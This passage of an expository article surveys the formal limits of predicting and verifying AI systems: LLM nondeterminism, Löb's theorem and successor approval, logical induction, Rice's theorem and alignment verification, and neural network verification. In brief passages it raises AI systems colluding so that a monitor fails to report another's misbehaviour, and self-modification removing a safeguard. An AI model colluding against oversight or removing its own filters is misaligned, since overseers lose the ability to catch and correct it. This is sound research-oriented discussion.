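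Ganguly's appeal to Gödel has a similar gap, because a theory that can't prove its own consistency may still be able to prove that a particular forecast is accurate. He also suggests that language models make more mistakes in long chains of reasoning for similar reasons, but calls this an illustration rather than evidence. The comparison with chaos is loose, because a model can check its steps and correct an error before it grows, for example by running the code it has written.

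### Predicting software by running a copy

Most of these limits concern a system that models itself from the inside, or a method that must work for every system. Engineers who want to know what a particular AI model will do can simply copy it, give the copy the same input and see what happens. They can then reset the copy and run it again. Nobody can do this with a person, who remembers the first trial and can't go back to the state they were in before it.

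Running a copy is consistent with Lloyd's theorem, because it takes as many steps as running the original. The copy can still finish first if it starts earlier or runs on faster hardware. Neither the copy nor the engineers need to understand how it works.

A copy used to predict a system's behavior must reproduce everything that affects the result. For a model that answers a single question, this may be just the weights, the input text and the settings. An AI agent that browses the web may also respond to the time of day, the pages it finds and the replies it gets from people, so even an exact copy of the agent will behave differently if a shop sells out of a product between the two runs.

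If a system runs a copy of itself and uses the result to make its decision, the regress returns. An exact copy would also run a copy before deciding, and so on. The system could tell the copy to skip this step, but the copy would then have a different input from the original and might choose differently.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

Language models often give different answers to the same question, mainly because the software usually chooses each token at random, according to probabilities that the model calculates. This variation need not mean that the models are unpredictable in principle. Engineers can make the choice of token repeatable by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, or by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token.

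Even at temperature zero, a model may give different answers to the same prompt. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The first 102 tokens were always the same, but then 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

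The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can affect the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, these tiny differences can change which one ranks higher. The model then continues from a different text, and the two answers diverge.

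These differences look random to a user, because the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. A model trying to predict its exact words would face the same difficulty, since it has no information about the other requests. But the calculation itself is deterministic, and He and colleagues made it repeatable by rewriting three of its operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The repeatable software is slower. In a test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with an improved repeatable version.

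Hardware also affects a model's output. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Jiayi Yuan and colleagues (2025) had models always pick the most probable token, and varied the batch size and the type and number of processors. With 16-bit arithmetic, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model varied by up to 9%, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. Using 32-bit arithmetic removed most of the variation. To save memory, Yuan and colleagues stored the weights in 16-bit form and converted them to 32-bit only when the calculation needed them.

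Companies usually leave random sampling on when they offer a model to the public, so one run of a copy shows only one of the things the model might do. Testers can run many copies to estimate how often each outcome occurs, but they may miss rare outcomes. If a model deletes a file in one run out of a thousand on average, a thousand independent runs have about a 37% chance of including no deletions.

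## Löb's theorem and reasoners that trust their own proofs

A proof can cover everything a system might do, unlike a set of test runs, so a cautious designer might build an AI agent that acts only after proving the action is safe. The agent would have to rely on its own proofs and on those of any successor it built. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. In 1955 Martin Löb proved a more general result about when a theory can prove that its own proofs are reliable.

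### Proofs about proofs

Write □P for "P is provable in this theory" and P → Q for "if P, then Q". Since logicians can encode a proof as a number, □P is itself a statement of arithmetic: "some number encodes a proof of P". Theories of the usual kind meet three *provability conditions*:

- *Checking*: if the theory proves P, it also proves □P. A person can check a finished proof line by line, and the theory includes enough arithmetic to carry out the same check.
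- *Combining*: the theory proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). To get a proof of Q, one writes out the proof of P → Q and the proof of P, and adds Q as the last line.
- *Nested checking*: the theory proves □P → □□P. This is the checking condition again, now as a statement inside the theory.

Anyone who relies on a theory accepts □P → P, "if P is provable, then P is true", for every P. Löb's theorem limits how much of this the theory itself can prove:

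> If a theory proves □P → P, then it already proves P.

Proving □P → P would be useful only while P is unsettled, because the implication follows trivially once the theory has proved P. But an engineer who has not yet proved that a bridge design is sound cannot prove, in the same theory, that a proof of its soundness would be reliable.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof uses a sentence L that states "if L is provable, then P". Gödel showed how to write such sentences in arithmetic, with much the same trick that lets a quine print its own text. Suppose the theory proves □P → P. It then also proves each of these lines:

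1. L → (□L → P), because this is what L states.
2. □(L → (□L → P)), by checking line 1.
3. □L → □(□L → P), by combining.
4. □L → (□□L → □P), by combining again.
5. □L → □□L, by nested checking.
6. □L → □P, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → P, from line 6 and the assumption that □P → P.
8. L, because line 7 is exactly what L states.
9. □L, by checking line 8.
10. P, from lines 7 and 9.

If P is "the Moon is made of cheese", then L is "if this sentence is provable, the Moon is made of cheese". The first six lines hold for any P and show only that a proof of L would lead to a proof of P. The problem is in line 7, which moves from "P is provable" to "P is true".

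Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin about sentences that assert their own provability, as Ahrenbach recounts in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024). Let H be "this sentence is provable". H is equivalent to □H, so the theory proves □H → H, and by Löb's theorem it proves H. Henkin's sentence is therefore both provable and true.

Gödel's second theorem follows if we let P be a falsehood, such as 0 = 1. A theory is consistent if it does not prove 0 = 1, which is the same as saying that □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If the theory could prove this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent.

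### An agent that has to approve its successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked what this means for an agent that acts only on proofs. Suppose such an agent controls the gates of a dam, and its goal, G, is that the water stays below a certain mark. It carries out an action *b* only after it has proved, in a theory T, that *b* → G. Its engineers now offer it a successor that is faster but uses the same theory and the same rule. Handing over control is also an action, so the agent must first prove that the water will stay below the mark if it does so. The argument looks easy:

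1. The successor's program lets it do *b* only if it has proved *b* → G in T.
2. So if it does *b*, then *b* → G is provable in T.
3. Whatever T proves is true, so *b* → G.
4. The successor does *b*, so G.

The agent cannot take step 3. It would need □(*b* → G) → (*b* → G) for every action the successor might choose, and by Löb's theorem T proves this only for actions that T already proves safe. This *Löbian obstacle* arises even though the agent has no particular doubt about the successor, which follows the same rule.

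The agent might instead try to prove that the successor will never do anything dangerous, such as opening every gate at once. To do so from the successor's rule alone, it would have to prove that T contains no proof that opening every gate is safe. But an inconsistent theory proves everything, so this would also prove that T is consistent. The engineers could hard-code a ban on opening every gate, but this works only for dangers they have thought of.

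Checking all the successor's actions in advance would defeat the purpose, since a better controller will find actions that the agent has not considered. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore wanted the agent to approve a successor by reasoning about how it decides, without predicting what it will do. They called this the *Vingean principle*. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that a property *tiles* if an agent with it is not motivated to change it. The property then repeats from one version of the agent to the next, like tiles across a floor.

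Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes a version of the obstacle that needs no handover. A machine builds an assistant to search for proofs in the machine's own theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved the statement the machine needs before it may act. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly in the theory, but it still cannot conclude that the statement is true. It has to check every line of the proof itself, although it already knows that the proof will pass. The same problem can arise without an assistant, when the machine has a short proof that a proof exists but the proof itself is too long to write out.

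### A chain of ever weaker theories

A stronger theory can prove a weaker one reliable, so an agent may be able to approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axioms "if T₀ proves P, then P", one for each statement P. Let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can take step 3 for a successor that uses T₂, because T₃ includes the axiom it needs. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The chain ends there, and each agent in it can prove less than the one before.

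Starting with a stronger theory allows more successors, but the sequence still ends. An agent that used a single theory combining T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on could approve a successor at any numbered level. It would have to pick a particular level, though, and each later successor would have to use a lower one until none were left.

The practical importance of this is less clear. A designer could start at level 10¹⁰⁰, which allows more replacements than any machine will ever make, and the extra axioms are easy to describe. But no agent in the chain can approve a successor as strong as itself, let alone one that has found good reasons to adopt a stronger theory.

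### Chains that never end

An infinite chain of theories can avoid the countdown. Theory number *n* includes the axioms "if theory number *n* + 1 proves P, then P", on the condition that *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. Anyone can check this condition for a given *n*. If set theory is consistent, the condition always holds, so every agent can approve a successor, and all the theories are consistent too.

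The drawback is that every theory in the chain proves F, the false statement that set theory is inconsistent. In theory number *n*, one can prove that if the next theory proves F, then F is true. The proof is by cases: either *n* encodes a proof of a contradiction in set theory, which makes F true, or it does not, and then anything the next theory proves is true. Since this holds for every theory in the chain, Löb's argument, applied to the whole chain at once, gives a proof of F in each theory. An agent with such a theory would have at least one false belief, and its designers would need some assurance that the agent never acted on it.

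Benja Fallenstein's *parametric polymorphism* lets the agent and its successor use the same theory. The theory refers to an unspecified whole number κ (kappa). Its additional axioms state that if κ is greater than 0, whatever the theory proves is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. Each handover lowers κ by one, but the programs don't need to change because they never specify its value.

The weakness is that the agent cannot prove outright that its successor will keep the water below the mark, only that it will do so "if κ is at least 1". This is because all the axioms remain true if κ is 0, when the extra ones have no effect, so any theorem that does not mention κ is already a theorem of ordinary arithmetic. The agent's designers would have to let it act on such conditional conclusions, which are guaranteed only for some unstated number of handovers.

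### Weaver's assertible statements

A simpler remedy is to let the machine act on a proof of □A as well as on a proof of A. Weaver agrees that this would let the machine act on its assistant's report, but shows that it fails in other cases. The machine might prove "A is true, or A is provable". It should be able to act in either case, but it may be unable to prove which case holds. Or it might prove that, for every number *n*, it can prove A(*n*), without being able to prove that A(*n*) holds for every *n*.

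No consistent theory of this kind can always take that last step. Let A(*n*) be "*n* does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". The theory can prove that each A(*n*) is provable, because either *n* does not encode such a proof, which a finite check can confirm, or it does, in which case the theory is inconsistent and proves everything. If the theory could also prove that A(*n*) holds for all *n*, it would prove its own consistency.

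The machine also cannot simply ignore the words "it is provable that" wherever they occur. Ordinary arithmetic proves "if arithmetic proves its own consistency, then arithmetic is inconsistent". Removing the reference to provability turns this into "if arithmetic is consistent, then arithmetic is inconsistent", which is false if arithmetic is consistent.

Weaver's solution adds the notion of *assertible* statements to the theory. A statement is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, whether or not a particular formal system can prove it. One may infer "A is assertible" from A, but the axioms do not allow the reverse inference. Weaver excludes it because accepting an axiom that allowed it would mean endorsing all justifications in advance, including those that relied on the axiom itself.

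The new system can prove that every one of its own theorems is assertible. This solves both difficult cases if the machine may act whenever it proves that a statement is assertible. "A is true, or A is provable" implies that A is assertible, because either alternative does. And if each A(*n*) is provable, then each is assertible, and a further axiom makes "A(*n*) for every *n*" assertible too. The system also proves that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the system cannot prove that it is consistent.

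The solution also requires a weaker logic. Consider the sentence M, "M is not assertible". If M were true, it would be assertible, which contradicts M, so the system proves that M is false. In ordinary logic it would follow that M is assertible, and the system would have to regard a falsehood as perfectly justified. Weaver therefore uses *intuitionistic logic*, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false.

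Weaver proves that if the original theory of arithmetic is sound, the new system never proves a false arithmetical statement or proves that one is assertible. But this proof comes from outside the system. The machine acts on statements it never derives, and its builders have to be satisfied that this is acceptable.

### Logics of knowledge that run into the same problem

Löb's proof works for any □ that meets the three conditions, as long as the sentence L exists, so it also applies to logics in which □ means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes" rather than "provable". Ahrenbach points out that the most common logics of knowledge meet all three conditions. They assume that anyone who knows P → Q and P also knows Q, that agents know every theorem, and that anyone who knows something knows that they know it. They also assume that whatever anyone knows is true, which is the statement □P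 → P. Löb's theorem then implies that the agent knows everything, including that 0 = 1.

Wolpert's physical knowledge also obeys the rule that knowing something implies knowing that one knows it. But Löb's theorem does not apply to it, because a device can know two facts without knowing what follows from them, so Löb's proof fails at line 3.

A defender of the standard logics could reply that sentences like L do not occur in them. Ahrenbach answers that people can understand such sentences, so a logic of human knowledge should allow them. Ahrenbach adds that game theorists already use self-reference when they define *common knowledge*, which is what everybody knows, everybody knows that everybody knows, and so on. The second point is weak, since logicians have proved that the usual logics remain consistent when common knowledge is added, because its definition cannot be used to construct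 L.

Ahrenbach proposes two alternatives, the "Reasonable" and "Supported" Löb-safe logics of knowledge and belief. Any such logic has to give up something that seemed obvious, and dropping the rule that an agent who knows something also knows that it knows it is not enough. Suppose that whatever the agent knows is true, and that the agent knows every theorem. Consider the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew it, it would be true, so the agent would not know it. This proves that the agent does not know the sentence. That makes the sentence a theorem, so the agent does know it, which is a contradiction. Richard Montague published an argument of this kind in 1963. It does not rely on the rule about knowing that one knows, so a safe logic that allows such sentences must also weaken the link between knowledge and truth, or allow theorems that the agent does not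 know.

### Replacing certainty with probability

Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In the same year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradiction. If the system assigns a statement a probability strictly between *a* and *b*, it assigns probability 1 to the claim that this probability lies between *a* and *b*.

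The rule handles a sentence G that states "the probability of G is below 0.7". If the system gave G a probability below 0.7, such as 0.6, it would be certain that the probability was below 0.7 and therefore certain of G, which would make the probability 1. If it gave G a probability above 0.7, such as 0.8, it would be certain that G was false, which would make the probability 0. The probability must therefore be exactly 0.7. The system is then certain that the probability lies between, say, 0.699 and 0.701, which leaves open whether G is true.

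The 2013 proof uses a generalisation of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which is also used to show that a forecast can stay true after it is announced. The proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but gives no method for calculating them, and Demski and colleagues describe the framework as computationally infeasible.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that a computer can use to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. It treats each statement as a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Every day, the system sets a price for each share, and a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps producing proofs. The system is a *logical inductor* if no trader whose strategy is efficient and whose possible losses are limited can make unlimited profits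 at these prices.

This requirement has many consequences. For example, if nobody can efficiently predict the distant digits of π, the inductor learns to give "the *n*th digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%. If a program's outputs always fall within a certain range, the inductor also learns this without running the program on every input.

The inductor also learns about its own prices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) proves a self-knowledge theorem: if today's price for a statement is between *a* and *b*, and not too close to either, the inductor comes to assign a probability close to 1 to the claim that the price is between *a* and *b*. The *paradox resistance* theorem covers statements that refer to their own price. An example for each day *n* is the sentence "on day *n*, the price of this sentence is below *p*". As *n* grows, the price of the day's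 sentence converges to *p*.

Suppose *p* is 70 cents. If the price on some day were 60 cents, the sentence would be true, and a buyer would make 40 cents a share. At 80 cents, the sentence would be false, and a seller would keep the 80 cents. A trader who could keep doing this would make unlimited profits, so the price has to approach 70 cents. Whether each sentence is true then depends on tiny movements around that price, which traders cannot exploit because the definition requires their orders to vary smoothly with the price. Foster and Vohra's forecaster cannot be exploited either, for a similar reason, since its opponent cannot see the exact number before acting.

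The *self-trust* theorem comes closest to what the agent at the dam was missing. Write ℙ*ₙ*(φ) for the price of a statement φ on day *n*, and let *m* be a later day. Roughly,

> ℙ*ₙ*(φ, given that ℙ*ₘ*(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as *n* grows". If the inductor supposes that it will later give φ a probability above 90%, it gives φ a probability of at least about 90% under that supposition today. The exact theorem blurs the threshold *p* slightly, since a sharp one would let the paradoxical sentences back in. It replaces "if I prove it, it is true" with "if I come to think it likely, it is likely", and Löb's theorem does not forbid this.

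Logical inductors can also become more confident that their own axioms are consistent, even though Gödel's theorem prevents those axioms from proving it. For any computable bound on proof length, however fast it grows from day to day, the inductor becomes almost certain that no proof within that bound derives a contradiction from the axioms. Its probability that the axioms never lead to a contradiction stays below 1 and does not approach 1 over time, because an inductor never becomes fully certain of a statement that the axioms do not prove.

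All of these guarantees are asymptotic. Garrabrant and colleagues write that the known bounds on how soon they take effect are poor, and call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The inductor's early prices can be almost anything, so the self-trust theorem gives an agent no guarantee about the prices on the particular day it must approve a successor. The theorem also covers only the inductor's own later beliefs, which will take more proofs into account, not a different program with its own goals.

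Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) take another approach in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. They want a *heuristic estimator*, a program that reads informal arguments about a quantity and returns a best guess, which further arguments may change. For example, a number near *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*. If we assume that whether *x* is prime is independent of whether *x* + 2 is prime, there should be about *N*/(ln *N*)² pairs of primes below *N* that differ by 2. The same reasoning gives a similar estimate for pairs that differ by 1, but that estimate changes once the program reads the further argument that one number in each such pair is even.

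Christiano and colleagues suggest that obstacles like Löb's do not seem to apply when such an estimator trusts its own estimates. An estimator can withdraw its guess, unlike a theory, which must keep the result of any false proof it endorses. But in 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties they say a good one should have.

### Limiting the length of proofs

Real machines search only for proofs up to some length, and for any particular limit this does, in a sense, remove the problem. Let □*ₖ*P mean "P has a proof of at most *k* characters". There are only finitely many texts of that length, so a proof in the theory can check them all. If one of them proves P, the theory proves P. If none does, the theory proves that □*ₖ*P is false. Either way, it proves □*ₖ*P → P. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) makes the related argument that designers can avoid the mathematical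 problems of infinite sets by defining AI systems with finite ones.

However, a proof that goes through every text of up to *k* characters is itself astronomically long, so an agent limited to *k* characters could not use it. The agent needs a general argument that doesn't list the cases, and in 2019 Andrew Critch proved that Löb's theorem returns at this point. Let P(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*. In a simplified form, the theorem is:

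> If a theory proves that □*ₖ*P(*k*) → P(*k*) for all large enough *k*, then it proves P(*k*) for all large enough *k*.

The bounded theorem can also help agents cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof of up to *k* characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

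DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself when *k* is large, although the setup seems circular because each program needs a proof about the other's search. Let P(*k*) be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". If P(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, the search will find it and DupocBot will cooperate. This follows directly from the code, so the theory proves □*ₖ*P(*k*) → P(*k*). By Critch's theorem, it then proves P(*k*) for large *k*, and both programs cooperate. Here the theorem that stops the agent at the dam from approving its successor leads two programs to cooperate, and neither has to trust the other's proofs in general.

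*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts this theory into Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It also settles what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so a short proof that CupodBot cooperates would give an equally short proof that DupocBot defects. CupodBot would find that second proof and defect, contradicting the first. Neither proof can exist, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

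Duclaux and colleagues study cooperation mainly because it can be harmful. If one AI system has the job of reporting another's misbehaviour, cooperation may mean that both keep quiet. In practice, programs seldom see each other's complete code, so Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs with only partial information about their opponents. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, the more the programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation could persist.

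### Tiling without proofs

An agent that maximises expected value doesn't need a proof before it acts, so it can avoid the obstacle in its original form. Demski and colleagues prove several tiling theorems for such agents. They use *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent that follows it chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it would face.

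The simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy, meaning its response to every possible situation, in one calculation. If the world rewards agents only for their behaviour, and not for how they arrive at it, then for any policy that involves self-modification there is an equally good one that produces the same behaviour without it. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that decides everything in advance makes no later decisions that it would need to trust.

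A more realistic agent decides one situation at a time and may fail to coordinate with itself. In their example, the agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that it presses red the other time, red is worth $4.50 on average and green only $1. It therefore presses red, although it would earn more by rewiring itself to press green both times.

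Demski and colleagues therefore assume that such traps do not arise. They prove that the agent has no strict preference for self-modification, even if it knows only the rule it will use to make its later choices and not the choices themselves. This is consistent with the Vingean principle, but the theorem needs strong assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one future choice. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

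A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the second assumption. If the agent's estimates are off by at most ε, a self-modification can look better than the best alternative by at most ε. Under further conditions, the average error shrinks to zero over time for an agent that learns from experience. One condition is that the agent's choice in one situation gives it no evidence about its choice in another, though the follow-up also explores ways to do without this.

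An average that shrinks to zero still allows large errors, provided they become rare. An agent that badly misjudged a self-modification on day 10, day 100, day 1,000 and so on would meet this standard. That would be good enough for most decisions, but one mistaken self-modification could permanently remove the safeguard. Demski and colleagues raise the related difficulty that an agent cannot learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself will be.

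The same mathematics may also apply to people deciding whether to trust an AI system. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a profile on a research training programme's website, describes current work that represents human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and progress in AI as another, to study when one should trust the other.

### Whether the obstacle affects trained AI systems

Löb's theorem applies to what a formal theory can prove, but a language model chooses its next token by a calculation on its weights that does not require a proof. If a model helps write the training code for its replacement, its developers can compare the two on tests and adopt the new one if it does better. The Löbian obstacle therefore does not apply directly to present systems, and it would not stop them from building or approving successors.

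The usual argument that the obstacle still matters is that small risks accumulate over a long series of replacements. Suppose each new version has a one-in-a-million chance of losing some safety property, independently of the others. After a million versions, the chance that the property has been lost at least once is about 63%. Establishing even the one-in-a-million figure would take extraordinarily thorough testing, and tests cover only situations that somebody thought to test, while a more capable successor may reach others. A proof about how every version decides would cover all situations at once, but the obstacle makes such a proof hard to get from inside. *Seeking Collaborators* argues that the "bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modifications is self-trust", because an agent that doubts its future decisions has a reason to change how it will make them.

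The main objection is that learning systems judge reliability from experience, as people do. A surveyor trusts her instruments because they have agreed with known distances, without any proof that they always will. An AI system could likewise check a sample of its successor's conclusions and estimate how often they are wrong. Löb's theorem does not limit such estimates. Hibbard similarly proposed in 2015 that designers estimate and minimise the probability of failure, because ethical properties are so hard to prove.

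This seems right as far as the theorem goes. Statistical trust has other weaknesses, since a good record on easy problems may be poor evidence of reliability on hard ones, but these weaknesses would remain even if Löb's theorem were false. Proofs depend on an accurate description of the machine and its goal. The agent at the dam could prove that its successor was safe and still flood the valley because of a faulty sensor.

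Even where people want proof, the system need not approve its own successors. Engineers outside the dam could use a stronger theory to prove that T is reliable, then approve successive controllers that all use T. No controller has to justify the theory it uses, so the countdown never starts. The engineers have to accept the stronger theory without a proof of its reliability, much as mathematicians accept their axioms. The arrangement fails only if the controllers choose their own replacements or adopt theories that the engineers have not examined.

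## Proving that an AI system is aligned

Engineers who examine an AI system from outside can use any theory they trust, so the Löbian obstacle does not stop them from proving things about it. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 does seem to stop them. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given nontrivial property. An AI system is *aligned*, roughly, if it does what its designers intend, which looks like a property of its behaviour. Several papers therefore conclude that nobody can verify alignment.

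### Rice's theorem

A property of behaviour depends only on what a program outputs, if anything, for each input. One example is "never outputs a command to delete files outside the project folder". "Has fewer than 100 lines" is not a property of behaviour, because a long program and a short one may behave identically. Anyone can check it by counting the lines. A property is *trivial* if every program has it or no program does.

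The proof turns a checker for the property into a solution to the halting problem. Take the property about deleting files, call the programs that have it safe, and suppose that a program `is_safe` always decides correctly whether a program is safe. Let `bad` be some unsafe program. To find out whether a program `p` ever stops on an input `x`, write:

```
def combined(y):
    p(x)
    return bad(y)
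```

The new program, `combined`, runs `p` on `x`, ignores the result and then does whatever `bad` does. If `p` stops, `combined` behaves exactly like `bad`, so it is unsafe. If `p` runs forever, `combined` never reaches its last line or outputs anything, so it is safe. We could therefore use `is_safe` to determine whether `p` stops on `x`, for any `p` and `x`, and Turing proved that no program can do this.

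The same argument works for every non-trivial property. If a program that runs forever without output lacks the property, we replace `bad` with a program that has it.

### From all programs to one program

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Alfonseca and colleagues apply this kind of argument to dangerous AI. Their *harming problem* is to decide whether a given program, run on given data, will harm humans. Their program HaltHarm runs a Turing machine and harms humans if the machine stops. A perfect harm-checker could therefore tell whether any Turing machine stops, which no algorithm can do, so no such checker exists. They infer that no algorithm can solve the containment problem for a superintelligent machine.

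The title overstates the result. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) points out that the proof applies only to the general case of arbitrary programs. It shows that no procedure can stop every harmful program and let every harmless one run. A procedure that blocked all programs would still prevent the harm, without deciding which ones are harmful.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) extends the argument to self-certification. Majumdar defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as performing well enough on a stated range of tasks within stated limits on time, memory and other resources. He proves that no computable procedure can tell, for every agent, whether it qualifies as AGI, so no agent can contain such a procedure. Majumdar concludes that plans for AI systems to improve themselves are "ill-posed" if they rely on the systems certifying their own generality.

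The proof has a gap, because Rice's theorem is about all programs, including those that run forever, while Majumdar's agents all keep to a budget. If there are finitely many tasks and a computer can score each one, a certifier can run the agent on every task and add up the scores. The question may still be undecidable for infinitely many tasks, but that would need its own proof. The conclusion also goes beyond the corollary, which only rules out a procedure that is right about every agent. An agent could certify itself with a proof about that one agent.

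Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs. For example, it takes one sentence to prove that a program whose only line is `return "hello"` never deletes a file. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) makes the same point about the halting problem.

The theorem does imply, though, that for any theory that proves only true statements, there are individual programs that it can prove neither safe nor unsafe. Otherwise, a computer could decide whether any program is safe by listing all possible proofs until it found one showing the program to be safe or unsafe, which the theorem rules out. For a property like never deleting certain files, all of these unprovable programs are in fact safe, because a record of an unsafe program issuing the forbidden command would prove it unsafe.

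A developer who runs only programs with a proof of safety will never run an unsafe one, but will have to reject some safe ones. This may be acceptable, since the developer can choose which program to write and can try to write one whose safety can be proved.

### Building a system around its proof

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no method can determine whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They argue that developers should build systems from parts already proved aligned, combining them only in ways that preserve alignment. There are infinitely many such systems, each with a proof that it is aligned.

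One of their designs filters outputs with a function called the judge. The judge examines each input and output, and if it rejects an output, the system returns a fixed reply that the judge is known to approve. Provided that the model inside always stops, the judge approves every output the system returns, however badly the model behaves. For the coding agent, the judge could look for commands that delete files outside the project folder, but a judge that recognises bad medical advice is much harder to write.

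Melo and colleagues also argue that if an AI system always halts, its other properties become decidable. This is true only if the size of the input is also limited. For example, a program could take a number *n*, run another program `p` for *n* steps, and output "delete" if `p` has stopped by then and "keep" if it hasn't. This program halts on every input, but it outputs "delete" for some *n* if and only if `p` eventually stops, so no general method can decide whether such a program ever outputs "delete".

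A neural network that reads exactly *L* bits has 2<sup>*L*</sup> possible inputs, and a checker could in principle try them all. For a language model that can read a million tokens, or about 17 million bits, the number of possible inputs has about five million digits. A model run repeatedly as an agent is also harder to check, because the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that forces the loop to stop.

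Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that considering only finite systems does not solve the problem. An algorithm can check a fixed finite system, but this can be *PSPACE-hard*, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with unlimited time and memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. And by Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, no general algorithm can decide whether a given property holds in every finite system.

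These limits apply to the worst case and to finite systems as a class. A developer needs to prove alignment only for the systems it runs, and can look for a design that has a short proof.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that a general AI system would modify itself, so a proof about its current version may not apply to later ones. He uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether it will still be safe after its next modification. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

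This argument again moves from a claim about all systems to a claim about one. An agent could rewrite its planning code every night but be unable to change its output filter. Its behaviour may never stabilise, yet one short proof about the filter would cover every version of the agent. Gumbau Mezquita would presumably not call this agent fully general, because it cannot make every possible change to itself. But people want general systems for the range of tasks they can do, and a system could do all of those tasks without being able to remove its own filter.

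### Why neural networks are hard to verify

Most current AI systems are neural networks, whose weights come from training and not from a programmer who had a proof in mind. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs. Each one computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If we know which units are on (positive), the network reduces to a linear formula, and its largest value over a range of inputs is easy to find. But *n* units can be on or off in up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, which is about a million billion for fifty units.

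No known method avoids this growth in the worst case, because a network can encode a logic puzzle such as *3-SAT*. The puzzle is to choose whether each letter is true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "A or B or not C", is true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a unit that computes ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 1 when this clause fails, which happens only when A and B are false and C is true. Otherwise it outputs 0.

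With one such unit for each clause, the network's first output can be 1 minus the number of failed clauses. Two more units for each letter can detect values strictly between 0 and 1, so a second output is 0 only if every letter is exactly 0 or 1. The puzzle then has a solution if and only if some input makes the first output 1 and the second 0. A verifier that could quickly answer every question of this kind would also quickly solve 3-SAT and thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

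*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 100 networks built in this way. The competition includes them to test the verifiers themselves, since the answers are known in advance.

### What current tools can verify

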